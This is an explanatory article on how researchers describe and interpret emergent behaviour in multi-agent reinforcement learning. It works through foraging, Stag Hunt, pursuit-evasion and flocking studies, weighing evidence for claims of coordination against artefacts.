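# Describing and interpreting emergent behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning

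## How learning agents are trained together and how their behaviour is recorded

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in one shared environment, usually a simulated one. Each agent receives numerical rewards and changes its behaviour to collect more of them, and what works best for one agent depends on what the others are doing. Engineers have applied the method to warehouse robots, board and video games, self-driving cars and automated trading. Agents rewarded only for a simple outcome often develop habits that nobody programmed or directly rewarded. In one well-known experiment, simulated hide-and-seek players barricaded themselves in with boxes. Researchers call such regular patterns emergent behaviour.

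Such a pattern is harder to interpret than to notice. It may be an adaptive strategy, which is behaviour that depends on relevant features of the situation or of the other agents and raises reward because of that dependence. Or it may be an artefact, which is a pattern better explained by the training procedure, the network, the simulator or the measure than by any use it has for the agent. The two can look identical on video, and specialists do not always agree on how to interpret a pattern. Economists, for example, still dispute whether pricing programs that settle on high prices have learned to collude.

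### Two agents on a grid

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), describes a small task that has most of the elements needed for the larger experiments. Two agents start in the top corners of a grid of 11 by 11 squares, with two items of food near the centre. Either agent can collect the smaller item alone. To collect the larger one, both agents must stand next to it and try to collect it on the same time step. On every step, each agent moves one square, tries to collect an item, or does nothing. The small item gives a reward of 1/3 to the agent that collects it, and the large item gives 1/3 to each agent. An episode, one complete run of the task, ends when both items are gone or after 50 steps.

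The formal name for such a set-up is a Markov game, or stochastic game, a model that Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought into the field in 1994. It has these parts:

- a set of states s; on the grid, a state consists of both agents' positions and a note of which items remain
- a set of actions for each agent, which together make up the joint action a = (a₁, a₂)
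- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function for each agent
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

Both foragers see the whole grid. In many other games each agent receives only an observation, a partial or noisy view of the state, and has to act on what it remembers of earlier views.

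An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities for each action. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, observations, actions and rewards in one episode. The return is the discounted total of an agent's rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, as in the textbook's experiment, a reward loses one per cent of its value for every step of delay, so an agent gets a higher return by collecting a positive reward sooner.

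Training starts from random behaviour. In the simplest method, independent Q-learning, each agent keeps a table estimating the return that will follow each of its own actions in each state. After each step it moves the relevant entry slightly towards what it has just experienced. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to explore; Albrecht and colleagues lowered the share of random actions from 100 to 5 per cent over the first 80,000 steps. In larger tasks a neural network replaces the table. To test the result, researchers freeze the policy, running it with learning and exploration switched off. The foragers ended up with the best possible joint policy, which takes 13 steps. The agent on the right walks straight to the large item and waits for the agent on the left, which collects the small item on its way.

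These two agents learn separately. Many of the best-known systems use self-play, in which agents play against or alongside copies, or earlier versions, of themselves. (The term also has a looser sense, in which the agents merely run the same learning algorithm.)

### Learning while the others learn

Take the moment when the right-hand forager stands beside the large item and tries to collect it. Early in training its partner wanders at random and is hardly ever in place, so the attempt earns nothing and its estimated value stays near zero. Many episodes later the same attempt from the same square brings 1/3. Nobody has touched the simulator. The partner has changed, and from where the first agent stands the partner is part of the world. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes this out as an effective transition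 rule, which for two agents is

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) × π₂(a₂ | s),

summed over the partner's possible actions a₂. The game fixes P. The partner's policy π₂ moves with every update, and P₁ moves with it. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It undermines the usual guarantees that a lone learner will settle on a good policy, and as Albrecht and colleagues note, the proofs that exist for several learners cover only restricted cases, such as games with two agents and two actions each.

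Training agents together also lets early chance events affect the behaviour they settle on. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose stag or hare. If both choose stag they get 4 each, and if both choose hare they get 2 each. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Suppose the partner picks stag with probability p. Hunting stag then gives 4p on average and hunting hare gives 2 + p, so stag is the better choice only when p exceeds 2/3. Learners that start by choosing at random have p = 1/2, where hare is better (2.5 against 2), and as each one chooses hare more often, hare's advantage grows for the other. If their early stag choices happen to coincide, however, p can rise above 2/3 and both can settle on stag, which gives them a higher reward. A single number, the seed, determines all the random choices in a run, so two runs with identical rules but different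 seeds can end in opposite behaviour.

Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026) studied this divergence directly in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which extends a 2025 preprint, *Understanding Individual Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a training run as a moving point whose coordinates are the adjustable numbers inside the two agents. Each update changes an agent's numbers according to their current values and the latest stretch of play, plus noise. The noise comes from exploration, chance events in the environment and the random sampling of data in each update. Because the play depends on both policies, neither agent's path can be understood without the other's. The aim is to find out whether the point comes to rest, circles or wanders.

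In one study, pairs of small neural networks were trained on four repeated two-choice games, and three agents were trained on a larger task of spreading out over landmarks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, agents that explored by making occasional random moves settled at one of two points. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the agents kept circling. The study's measure of how widely the agents kept moving averaged 0.10 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2.35 for Matching Pennies over eight seeds. Changing the exploration setting alone could alter these results. The circling in Matching Pennies stopped when no exploration remained at the end of training, and resumed when a small amount was kept. With a different exploration rule, which chooses actions more often the better they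 look, most Prisoner's Dilemma runs ended up near mutual defection.

This is good evidence that identical settings can lead to different outcomes, but weaker evidence that the agents behave differently. Under the occasional-random-move rule, the coordinates do not translate into action probabilities, and two networks with different estimates can choose the same actions, so two resting points may represent the same way of playing. The labels are also approximate. One of the measures, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which nearly identical runs drift apart, and the study's key treats a positive value as a sign of chaos. Yet Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpreted Matching Pennies, which had an exponent of 0.039, as cycling.

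Researchers who compare seeds do find differences in behaviour. Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, trained agents for a game in which two players compete to paint tiles, using ten seeds and keeping everything else fixed. Against an opponent that moved at random, the trained agents won between 55.7 and 93.9 per cent of their games, depending on the seed. The two weakest were still improving when training stopped, so part of that range may reflect how quickly the agents learned. Common behaviours may also vary less between seeds than rare ones. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) compared agents from five seeds in a game of hints and discards, and found that the frequent conventions were similar across runs. Every category that varied widely between seeds made up less than one per cent of plays.

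Two agents trained together can also settle on a convention that fails with other partners. The standard check is cross-play, which tests an agent with partners from other training runs. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes such a test for simulated cars, with five seeds per setting. The cars coped with partners from other runs, which the study attributes to their common starting point, a policy that imitated human driving.

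### What researchers write down

Return is the usual first record, along with other task-efficiency measures such as captures per episode, win rate or time to finish. These numbers show how well a task went and very little about how. The foragers make this plain. Imagine three versions of the agent on the right:

- one walks to the large item and tries to collect it on every step until the item disappears
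- one walks to the item, stands idle while its partner is away, and tries only once the partner has arrived
- one dawdles in its corner and reaches the item at the same moment as its partner

This task penalises neither failed attempts nor idle steps, so all three bring the same rewards on the same steps, and therefore the same return. Someone watching a video would probably describe both the persistent agent and the attentive one as "waiting for its partner". However, only the attentive agent responds to its partner, while the persistent one would keep trying even if the partner never left its corner.

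Win rates also have the problem that they depend on the opponent. In one version of Singh's game, two agents trained against each other, and the win rate between them stayed near 50 per cent throughout. Over a further 4,000 episodes of training, one agent's win rate against a random opponent fell from 73.5 to 21.6 per cent. The agents had specialised in playing each other, and because they did so at the same pace, the win rate between them, which is the usual measure, stayed level. Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, have the same problem. They condense many match results into one number per player, and a gap of 400 points predicts a score of about 91 per cent for the stronger side. However, the ratings are valid only for the pool of players that produced them. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three may end up with the same rating.

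Littman's 1994 experiments tested frozen policies against several kinds of opponent in a toy version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. One policy, trained by Q-learning against another Q-learner, won 99.5 per cent of its completed games against random play, 76.3 per cent against a simple hand-written player, and none against a challenger trained specially to beat it. A policy trained by Q-learning against random play won 99.4, 26.1 and 0 per cent against the same kinds of opponent. Littman examined the first policy and found that it had hit on a perfect defence against the hand-written player "by luck".

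Event counts describe behaviour more directly. A researcher defines an event in advance, such as two agents converging on one target, and counts how often it occurs. Hill (2025) did this in *Co-Evolving Complexity* for a game in which four defenders hold one end of a board against units sent by a learning attacker. The attacker "flanked", sending threats down opposite sides at once, in 94.0 per cent of episodes, against 10.3 per cent when both sides acted at random. The random players are a null model, a comparison case that shows how often a pattern appears without the supposed strategy. Counts per episode also depend on how long episodes last. Trained agents flanked 4.85 times per episode and random ones 0.128 times, a ratio of 38. But the trained agents' episodes lasted 83 steps and the random ones 19, so the ratio per step is about 9, which is still large.

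Unlike counts, position heatmaps and trajectory plots preserve spatial information. For example, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) plots the angles from which pursuers closed in at the moment of capture, with one row for each pursuit strategy. A heatmap pools many episodes, so it can show where agents tend to be but not whether one moved because another did.

Video with a written description is the richest record and the least controlled, because the researcher chooses both the clip and the verbs used to describe it. Social scientists have long had procedures for turning such material into categories, and Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated one of them, grounded theory, in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*. Their software labels passages in agents' trajectories, groups the labels and repeats until no new categories appear. Across six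 collections of trajectories, it recovered between 73 and 91 per cent of the kinds of failure that human annotators had listed, and found some they had missed. Such procedures make a description easier to audit, but they do not show whether a label such as "helps its partner" is true.

A last group of records looks at the policy itself. Khlifi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*, argue that return alone hides too much, and propose three additions:

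- policy entropy, −Σ π(a | o) log π(a | o), which is high when an agent spreads its choices over many actions and low when it commits to a few
- update divergence, which measures how far each training update shifts the policy
- a tally of how often each agent uses each action when tested

They tried these on foraging tasks like the one above and on a simulated warehouse. In the warehouse, the tally showed that the successful policies relied heavily on the "do nothing" action, which the unsuccessful ones had not learned to do. Their explanation of why one algorithm beat another at foraging is more tentative. The performance gap held over ten seeds, but the diagnostics behind the explanation come from a single seed. They hypothesise that the gap was caused by a setting that limits the size of each update, but they did not test this by changing the setting. Other methods rank the parts of an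 observation by their influence on an action. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) points out that such rankings usually cover one decision at a time and work poorly for patterns that span many steps.

### Four claims in one phrase

"The agents learned to cooperate" can mean at least four things, and a writer with evidence for one of them can easily end up asserting the others.

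The most modest claim about a pattern is that it occurs reliably. To support it, a researcher needs frozen policies, a definition of the pattern fixed beforehand, a null model and a fair number of seeds. Results from only a few seeds can be badly misleading even with one agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 finding by Henderson and colleagues that changing only the seed could produce learning curves that did not overlap. Agarwal and colleagues later calculated that comparing averages from five runs per task, on a standard set of video games, would make a worthless change look like an improvement more than half the time.

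A behaviour can occur reliably without raising return, so the claim that it raises return needs separate evidence. To test the claim, the researcher has to change the behaviour, hold everything else fixed and compare returns. In the foraging example, return would fall if the right-hand agent were made to arrive late, but would not change if the agent waited in its corner and still arrived on time. This would show that return depends on the agent arriving on time, not on it waiting next to the food. A correlation between behaviour and return across episodes is a poor substitute for this test, because longer episodes leave time for more of both.

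Testing the claim that the behaviour depends on what the other agents do requires an intervention, a test that deliberately changes one thing, such as a message or a partner's move, and records the response. For example, an experimenter can hold the left-hand forager in its corner and check whether the right-hand one acts differently. A drop in the right-hand forager's return is not evidence of dependence, because the large item requires two agents and the return will drop under any policy. Grupen instead intervened inside the agents, using policies built to pass their decisions through readable estimates, for example of a teammate's orientation. Overwriting the estimates damaged the performance of teams that coordinated and exposed both agents that acted independently and "lazy" ones that left the work to others. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a stated fact from a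 network's internal activity, gives weaker support. It can show that the network carries information about the partner, but an intervention is needed to show whether the policy uses it.

The strongest claim is that the agents learned the behaviour because of its benefit. Tests on trained agents cannot establish this, because the claim is about how the behaviour was learned. A researcher has to retrain the agents with the benefit removed and see whether the behaviour still appears. Hill ran a similar test by training the attacker against defenders that never learned. Flanking then appeared in only 13.7 per cent of episodes. Those episodes averaged just 14 steps, but at the earlier rate an episode of that length would contain about 0.8 flanking moves, so the shorter episodes do not explain the drop. The matching control for the defenders is harder to interpret. They seldom spread out against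 a random attacker, but spreading is a response to several simultaneous threats, which a random attacker may rarely pose.

Retraining can also show that the obvious explanation of a behaviour is wrong. Singh's agents received a bonus for winning, but they learned to win mostly from small rewards for each tile gained or locked. When Singh removed the bonus, the retrained agent still won 87.1 per cent of its games against random play, compared with 93.9 per cent for the same seed with the bonus. This was a single run, so the exact gap means little, but the agent clearly did not need the bonus to win most of its games. Shared rewards cause a related problem. If a whole team is rewarded whenever any member collects food, an agent that was doing something irrelevant at the time is rewarded too, and training can repeatedly reinforce the irrelevant act.

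### Where artefacts come from

At least five sources can produce a pattern that looks like a strategy.

- Exploration. Agents adapt to the random moves that their partners make during training, and those moves can sustain a pattern by themselves, as the circling in Matching Pennies did.
- Limited training situations. Every episode of the foraging task starts from the same position, so an agent can do perfectly by heading for a fixed square and pressing "collect". It will look attentive until someone moves the food. A single familiar opponent has the same effect, as with Singh's specialists.
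- Shared network layers. To save computation, researchers often train one network to control all the agents. Khlifi and colleagues saw agents behave alike and put it down to this sharing. In Yamaguchi's experiments, in which agents navigated a grid to a common goal, each agent fed the shared network a label with its own identity. Across different grid sizes and levels of crowding the agents fell into coordinated, fragile and jammed regimes. Without the labels the regimes vanished. Yamaguchi concludes that small asymmetries between agents drive the whole pattern, which is plausible, but it also means that the pattern hung on an input that the experimenter had added.
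- Flaws in the simulator or the code around it. Singh's first version paid agents again on every step for each tile they had ever locked, and returns ran to 10,000 in either direction. The code then decided the winner by comparing those corrupted totals. Any fondness for locking tiles among those agents would have reflected a bookkeeping error.
- The measure. The published formula for Khlifi and colleagues' action tally passes the counts through a softmax, a function that turns differences into ratios exponentially. Applied to raw counts, it would make an action used 30 times look about 150 times as common as one used 25 times, and an agent with mildly uneven habits would appear to do only one thing.

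## Pursuit games: do the hunters cooperate, and why do the prey flock?

In a pursuit game, simulated predators try to touch a prey that can usually outrun any one of them. Researchers have used such games to study coordination since the 1980s. A lone predator rarely catches faster prey, so a high catch rate suggests teamwork. Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) tested this inference in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning*.

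Their three predators and one prey moved in a bounded two-dimensional arena. The prey could accelerate 33 per cent harder than any predator and had a top speed 25 per cent higher. When any predator touched the prey, all three predators received the same reward and the prey received a penalty. Barton and colleagues compared three kinds of predator:

- Chasers accelerated straight towards the prey and ignored one another.
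- Spring predators also headed for the prey, but simulated springs tied them together, so that each one's movement pulled on the others.
- Learners used MADDPG, a training method in which each agent has one network that chooses actions and another, the critic, that judges them. During training, each critic receives information about every agent's situation and actions. Afterwards each agent acts on its own observations.

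The prey was a learner in every condition. After 100,000 training episodes, Barton and colleagues froze the policies and recorded ten episodes for each kind of predator. The chasers earned a mean reward of 1.85 per episode, the spring predators 4.29 and the learners 13.70. The paper labels these figures "log scaled", which is probably a mistake. Its text describes the learners' advantage as roughly an order of magnitude, which is close to the plain ratio of 7.4 between the learners' and chasers' figures. If the figures were natural logarithms, the learners would have earned about 140,000 times as much as the chasers.

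### Tracing one predator's influence on another

To measure coordination separately from reward, Barton and colleagues borrowed a method from ecology called convergent cross mapping, which Sugihara and colleagues published in 2012. The reasoning runs in the opposite direction to what one might expect. If predator A influences predator B, then B's path carries traces of A's, and it should be possible to reconstruct A's path from B's. In outline, the method works like this:

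1. Record the positions of A and B at every time step.
2. Describe each moment of B's path by a short run of positions, such as the present one and a few earlier ones. Each run is a point in a space of several dimensions.
3. To estimate where A was at a given moment, find the other moments at which B's recent path looked most similar. Average A's positions at those moments, giving the closest matches the most weight.
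4. Compare the estimates with A's real positions.
5. Repeat with longer and longer stretches of the recording. If A influences B, more data will bring closer matches, and the estimates will improve until they level off. This improvement is the "convergence" in the name.

In a pursuit game, the method can find a link between two predators that ignore each other. Both follow the same prey, so each one's path contains information about the prey and therefore about the other predator. To address this, Barton and colleagues made one predator move like a double pendulum (a rod swinging from the end of another rod) during the test, so that its path was erratic and had nothing to do with the prey. If the other predators' paths still contained information about this one, the shared prey could no longer be the reason.

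The pendulum predator could still influence the others indirectly, if the prey flee from it and the others follow the prey. But the same route would have given the chasers influence too, and they showed none.

| Predators | Mean reward per episode | Influence of the replaced predator on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Chasers | 1.85 | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Spring predators | 4.29 | Strong |
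| Learners | 13.70 | Barely more than for chasers |

The most successful predators therefore showed hardly more influence on one another than predators that could not coordinate. The spring predators showed plenty of influence but earned less than a third of the learners' reward, so high influence does not guarantee useful cooperation either. In a follow-up paper, *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*, Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018) proposed rewarding agents directly for influence, but expected that maximizing the measure would probably make the agents oscillate in response to each other and neglect the task.

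The experiment is good evidence that a high score does not establish coordination, but weaker evidence that the learners ignored one another in normal play. They had never trained with a partner that swung like a pendulum, and a network can respond to unfamiliar input in almost any way. A policy might also respond to a partner only when doing so is useful, for example when the partner is closing in from the far side of the prey. A pendulum would seldom create that situation, whereas springs pull all the time. Test episodes also lasted 2,000 steps, compared with 25 in training, which adds to the doubt. A fairer test would replace one predator with a recording of a trained predator from another episode, which would move in a familiar way without reacting to the current prey.

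Members of the same laboratory later came to a different view of MADDPG. *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition* (Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include two of Barton's co-authors, cites later experiments in which teammates did significantly influence one another's actions.

### Hunting well without teammates

Sharma and colleagues' own experiment was about the prey, which they call the evader. They trained three pursuers and one evader together with MADDPG, froze the evader, and recorded 1,000 episodes against each of five teams. One team was the pursuers from training. The other four were mixtures of scripted chasers and scripted "interceptors", which calculate where they can cut the evader off if it keeps its current speed and direction. Neither scripted type responds to its teammates.

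Three chasers touched the evader 144 times in 1,000 episodes, and three interceptors touched it 1,377 times. Aiming ahead of the prey therefore raised the score almost tenfold without any cooperation. That is a larger advantage than Barton's learners had over chasers. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, though, because Barton's prey had trained against the chasers it faced and this evader had not. The trained pursuers did far better than either group, with 99,700 touches. They may have worked as a team, or each may have learned the habits of the one evader they had trained with, but the counts are not enough to tell which.

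Sharma and colleagues divided the arena into a grid and counted the steps the evader spent in each cell. In the resulting heatmaps, the evader appeared to circle. They also calculated its average distance from the middle of its own path, in an arena that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. Against the scripted teams, this distance was always between 0.5 and 0.55, in two separate clusters. Against the trained pursuers, it was between 0.75 and 0.85. Given the heatmaps, standard classifiers identified which team the evader had faced with 96 to 99 per cent accuracy. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the evader's policy contains several strategies for different opponents, including some that never appeared against the pursuers from training.

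The heatmaps do not require that conclusion. Any evader that reacts to its pursuers will take different paths when different pursuers chase it, even if it follows a single fixed rule such as "head for the widest gap". A classifier can detect those differences even if the evader has only one strategy. Running a simple scripted evader against the same five teams would show how much of the pattern comes from the pursuers. On the distance measure, an evader that spent equal time in every part of this arena would average about 0.77, so the value against the trained pursuers is not in itself a sign of circling. All the results also come from one trained model.

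### Signals in a change of position

Grupen, Lee and Selman (2021), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, made a bolder claim, that their pursuers learned to communicate through their positions. They used three pursuers and an evader in a world without edges, where an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the other. The evader followed a script. It chose the direction θ that minimised

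Σ (1/rᵢ) cos(θ − θᵢ),

where rᵢ is the distance to pursuer i and θᵢ is the direction in which that pursuer lies. In effect it ran for the widest gap and gave nearby pursuers more weight. The pursuers received 50 points for a capture and lost 0.1 on every other step.

Slow pursuers acting at random would almost never catch this evader, so they would have nothing to learn from. Grupen and colleagues therefore started the pursuers 20 per cent faster than the evader and gradually slowed them down. In the earliest phase, a script also drove them straight at the evader. After this training, the pursuers could catch the evader even at half its speed. Pursuers that simply chased it failed once they lost their speed advantage, and a hand-designed encircling strategy failed at 80 per cent of the evader's speed.

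The most informative comparison is with pursuers that trained in the same way but could not see their teammates. These also failed at 80 per cent. At the moment of capture, each approached from its own fixed angle, as if one always came from the left and another from the right. They had evidently learned to divide the approaches during training, although none could respond to a teammate during the hunt. A test like Barton's would find no direct influence between such pursuers, but it would be odd to say they did not coordinate. The pursuers with full vision also had preferred angles but varied them more.

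This comparison shows that slow pursuers do better when they can see their teammates, but not that the teammates' positions work as signals between partners. The evader flees from all three pursuers, so a pursuer that can see the other two can better predict where the evader will turn next, and this might account for the entire benefit.

Grupen and colleagues also measured influence with a quantity called instantaneous coordination. It is the mutual information between one pursuer's action at one step and another's action at the next:

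I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ) = Σ p(aᵢ, aⱼ) log₂ [p(aᵢ, aⱼ) / (p(aᵢ) p(aⱼ))].

The result is zero if one action gives no information about the other, and one bit if the first action settles what would otherwise be an even choice between two options. The pursuers with full vision reached 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 for the other strategies. In Grupen's later thesis, the share of steps with above-average influence reached nearly 30 per cent for these pursuers at low speeds, and was mostly 10 to 15 per cent for the rest.

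Pursuers that respond to the same evader will have related actions whether or not they respond to each other. Barton and colleagues used their pendulum to avoid this problem, but this measure still has it. Grupen and colleagues found an example, which they called "phantom coordination". As they slowed down the simple chasers, which ignore their teammates, the chasers' influence score rose slightly. In one recording, the three chasers formed a triangle around the evader for 60 steps while it zigzagged in the middle, although each was only taking the shortest route. The learned pursuers scored well above these chasers, but nobody replaced a learned pursuer to see how the others would respond.

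Grupen and colleagues watched recordings in which the pursuers seemed to shift slightly when their teammates moved, and occasionally backed away from the evader to keep the formation intact. They likened this to the way wolves and dolphins adjust to one another while hunting, and considered it encouraging evidence of implicit communication. Their photographs of wolves, however, come from a 2011 paper by Muro and colleagues, *Wolf-pack hunting strategies emerge from simple rules in computational simulations*. If simple rules can produce hunting that looks like that of wolves, a resemblance to wolves is poor evidence of communication. Grupen and colleagues also define an implicit signal very broadly, as any information that an agent's physical position gives to others, whether or not the agent intends to communicate.

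### Chasers and blockers

Biologists reserve "collaboration" for hunts in which predators take different and complementary roles, as when some lions chase while others block the escape route. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) looked for this division of roles. They varied the number of predators from one to three, the predators' acceleration relative to the prey's, and whether a capture rewarded every predator or only the one that made it. Each predator learned separately, with its own network.

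Predators that could accelerate as hard as the prey or harder caught it in nearly every episode, even alone, so Tsutsui and colleagues concentrated on predators with 80 per cent of the prey's acceleration. To see whether groups of these did better than their numbers would suggest, they used a simple prediction. If one predator succeeds with probability H₁, then n predators that hunt independently should succeed with probability

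Hₙ = 1 − (1 − H₁)ⁿ.

If a lone predator succeeded 20 per cent of the time, for example, two hunting independently should succeed 36 per cent of the time and three about 49 per cent. The actual groups did much better than predicted, except for pairs in which only the captor received the reward.

This formula is a rather weak null model because predators can affect one another's chances without cooperating. For example, a prey that flees from one may run into another. Tsutsui and colleagues also counted an episode as a success if the prey left the arena, which may be more likely when more predators are chasing it. Trios of predators did about equally well with shared and individual rewards, so they did not need shared rewards to beat the formula's prediction.

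The evidence for separate roles comes mainly from heatmaps. When only the predator that caught the prey was rewarded, both predators in a pair spent their time in much the same places as the prey, and their heatmaps correlated with the prey's at 0.83 and 0.78. When the pair shared the reward, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.01, with one predator following the prey and the other staying in a small part of the arena. In trios with shared rewards, the correlations were 0.17, 0.54 and 0.03. Tsutsui and colleagues also compared each predator's choices with what a predator trained alone would have chosen in the same situation. They concluded that some predators had become chasers and others blockers.

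A predator that stays away from the prey might be idle rather than blocking, since it receives the shared reward either way. The success rates are evidence against this, because a pair with an idle member would succeed about as often as a lone predator, and pairs with shared rewards succeeded far more often. A more direct test would be to remove the supposed blocker from a trained pair, or make it wait somewhere else, and see how many captures are lost.

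Retraining with a different reward gives some evidence about why the roles developed. When only the predator that makes the capture is rewarded, the blocker gets nothing, and pairs trained this way did not divide the work. This is what one would expect if predators learn to block because blocking is rewarded. However, the study's ten "random seeds" were different starting positions for the tests, not separate training runs, so it is unclear how often the same roles would appear if the training were repeated.

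The blocker's behaviour does not have to be complicated. Tsutsui and colleagues wrote rules for two predators that produced similar hunts. One predator chases, takes shortcuts or approaches, depending on the distances involved. The other chases when it is closer to the prey than its partner. When its partner is closer and near enough to the prey, the second predator goes to a fixed waiting place at the top or bottom of the arena. It therefore responds to its partner's position, but the rules involve no reasoning about what the partner intends. They are a possible account of the trained networks, which might reach similar behaviour in some other way.

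The trained predators also coped with unfamiliar prey. Ten men steered the prey with a joystick, and larger groups of predators again caught it more often, although the networks' internal activity showed that the situations differed from those in training. A lone predator sometimes behaved oddly, such as by staying in one place. This test shows that the hunting skill carries over to new opponents, but it does not test the cooperation itself, because the predators kept the partners they had trained with.

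### Flocking from a reward for survival

Prey also form patterns. Earlier simulations of flocking often built grouping into the reward, for example by penalising an agent that lost its neighbours. In *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, Li, Li and Zhao (2023) left such terms out. A prey lost one point when a predator touched it, and the predator gained one. They trained three predators and ten prey together, usually in a world without edges. The prey shared one network and the predators shared another. Each agent observed its own position, velocity and heading, and the relative positions and headings of up to six predators and six prey.

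After 2,000 episodes the prey moved in groups that faced the same way. Li and colleagues used two measures to record this:

- Sparsity is the average distance from each prey to its nearest neighbour, as a percentage of the greatest possible distance in the arena. It fell from 22 to about 19 per cent.
- Alignment is half the length of the sum of two neighbours' heading arrows, each of length one. It is 1 if they face the same way and 0 if they face opposite ways. It rose from 0.65 to about 0.82.

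Both starting values are what chance would produce. Ten prey scattered at random in this arena would have a sparsity of about 23 per cent, and random headings give an average alignment of 2/π, or 0.64. Averaged over whole episodes, the prey became much better aligned but only slightly more crowded. Once a flock had formed within an episode, sparsity and alignment reached about 15 per cent and 0.96.

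Prey might face the same way only because they are all running from the same predator. To check this, Li and colleagues removed the predators after training, and the prey still aligned. They also trained prey without any predators, and those prey did not flock. However, the reward included a small penalty for accelerating and turning, as well as the penalty for being caught. Without predators, only the movement penalty remained, so the best policy was to do nothing. The second control therefore shows only that prey need a reason to move before they learn to move together, not that moving together helps them survive.

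Li and colleagues describe flocking as a strategy that prey use to avoid predators, but they also suggest that it is largely a passive result of predators squeezing and steering the prey. If flocking is a strategy, a prey should get caught less often because it flocks. One could test this by stopping some prey from aligning, while leaving them free to flee, and comparing how often predators catch them with how often they catch the rest.

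The evidence about the predators comes from short clips. When a chased prey joined a flock, a predator slowed down and stayed put for a while. Li and colleagues describe this as confusion, after a known effect in real predators. They had trained these policies with ten prey and tested them with 50, so the predator may have hesitated partly because there were more prey than in training.

In a walled arena, the prey swirled in a circle only when Li and colleagues added a penalty of 0.1 for touching a wall. With a reward for survival alone, the prey flocked much as before but gathered along the walls.

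### The line halfway between predators

*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, a later study by the same three researchers and Yize Mi, investigates how the trained prey decide where to go. It first uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input feature contributes to one output of a network. SHAP fills in the features' actual values one at a time, in different orders, while the remaining features take values from other recorded situations. A feature's score is the average change in the output when its actual value replaces the substitute.

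The position of the nearest predator had the most effect on how prey turned. The prey's acceleration depended very little on what they observed, and they still formed compact groups when the researchers forced them to accelerate as hard as possible. The SHAP scores need careful interpretation, because the horizontal and vertical parts of a predator's position received different scores although the simulated world is the same in both directions. The researchers attribute this difference to uneven data and to the dependence of SHAP scores on context.

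The researchers therefore retrained the prey with some inputs masked, and tested them over 20 seeds. Without information about their neighbours' headings, the prey still grouped and aligned. Their networks have no memory, so they could not infer the headings from successive positions either. Alignment can evidently develop without copying the neighbours' direction, the central rule in many classic flocking models. The original prey, which did receive the headings, might still have used them. Masking relative positions abolished the collective behaviour, but this result is hard to interpret because the study does not separate the positions of neighbours from those of predators. Prey that cannot locate predators have little basis for fleeing, alone or in a group.

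The study's main tool is the Agent Response Map. The researchers freeze one moment of an episode and place a virtual prey, invisible to all the real agents, at one point after another across the arena. At each point they work out what the virtual prey would observe, feed this to the trained network and colour the point according to the network's output, so the map shows how a prey would turn at each point. The turning response changed abruptly along the boundary of the predators' Voronoi diagram, and the real prey gathered along that boundary.

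A Voronoi diagram divides a space into regions according to which of several given points is nearest. If two predators stand on an open plane at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the boundary between their regions is the vertical line x = 0. A prey at (0.3, 0) is 0.7 away from the right-hand predator and 1.3 away from the left-hand one, so if it flees from the nearest predator, it moves left. Once it crosses the line, the left-hand predator is nearer, and the same rule turns it back. Other prey that follow this rule will also arrive at the line, and they will form a group without any attraction to one another.

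In the experiments, the prey settled at an average distance of 0.05 from the boundary. They returned to that distance after the predators moved and after a sudden push. Three hand-written flocking models settled at about 0.10. The study concludes that the prey implicitly learned the geometry of the arena and used the boundary as a target.

A simpler explanation fits the same evidence. The network receives the predators in order of distance, nearest first. When the virtual prey crosses the boundary, the two nearest predators swap places in that list, and the input changes abruptly. Since the nearest predator's position has the most effect on turning, the output should also change abruptly there, whether or not the network represents the boundary. The real prey's movement towards the line does not depend on this ordering, but fleeing from the nearest predator would produce that movement too.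 A scripted prey that only fled from the nearest predator would be a better comparison than the flocking models, because it would show whether learned geometry is needed to explain any of the behaviour.

The finding helps explain how prey can end up together without being rewarded for it. It doesn't show whether prey at the boundary survive longer than prey elsewhere, and it can't explain why prey stay aligned after the predators have gone, since there is then no boundary. The prey's shared network may be part of the reason. Two nearby prey observe nearly the same position and similar surroundings, so the network may turn them in similar ways without either reacting to the other.

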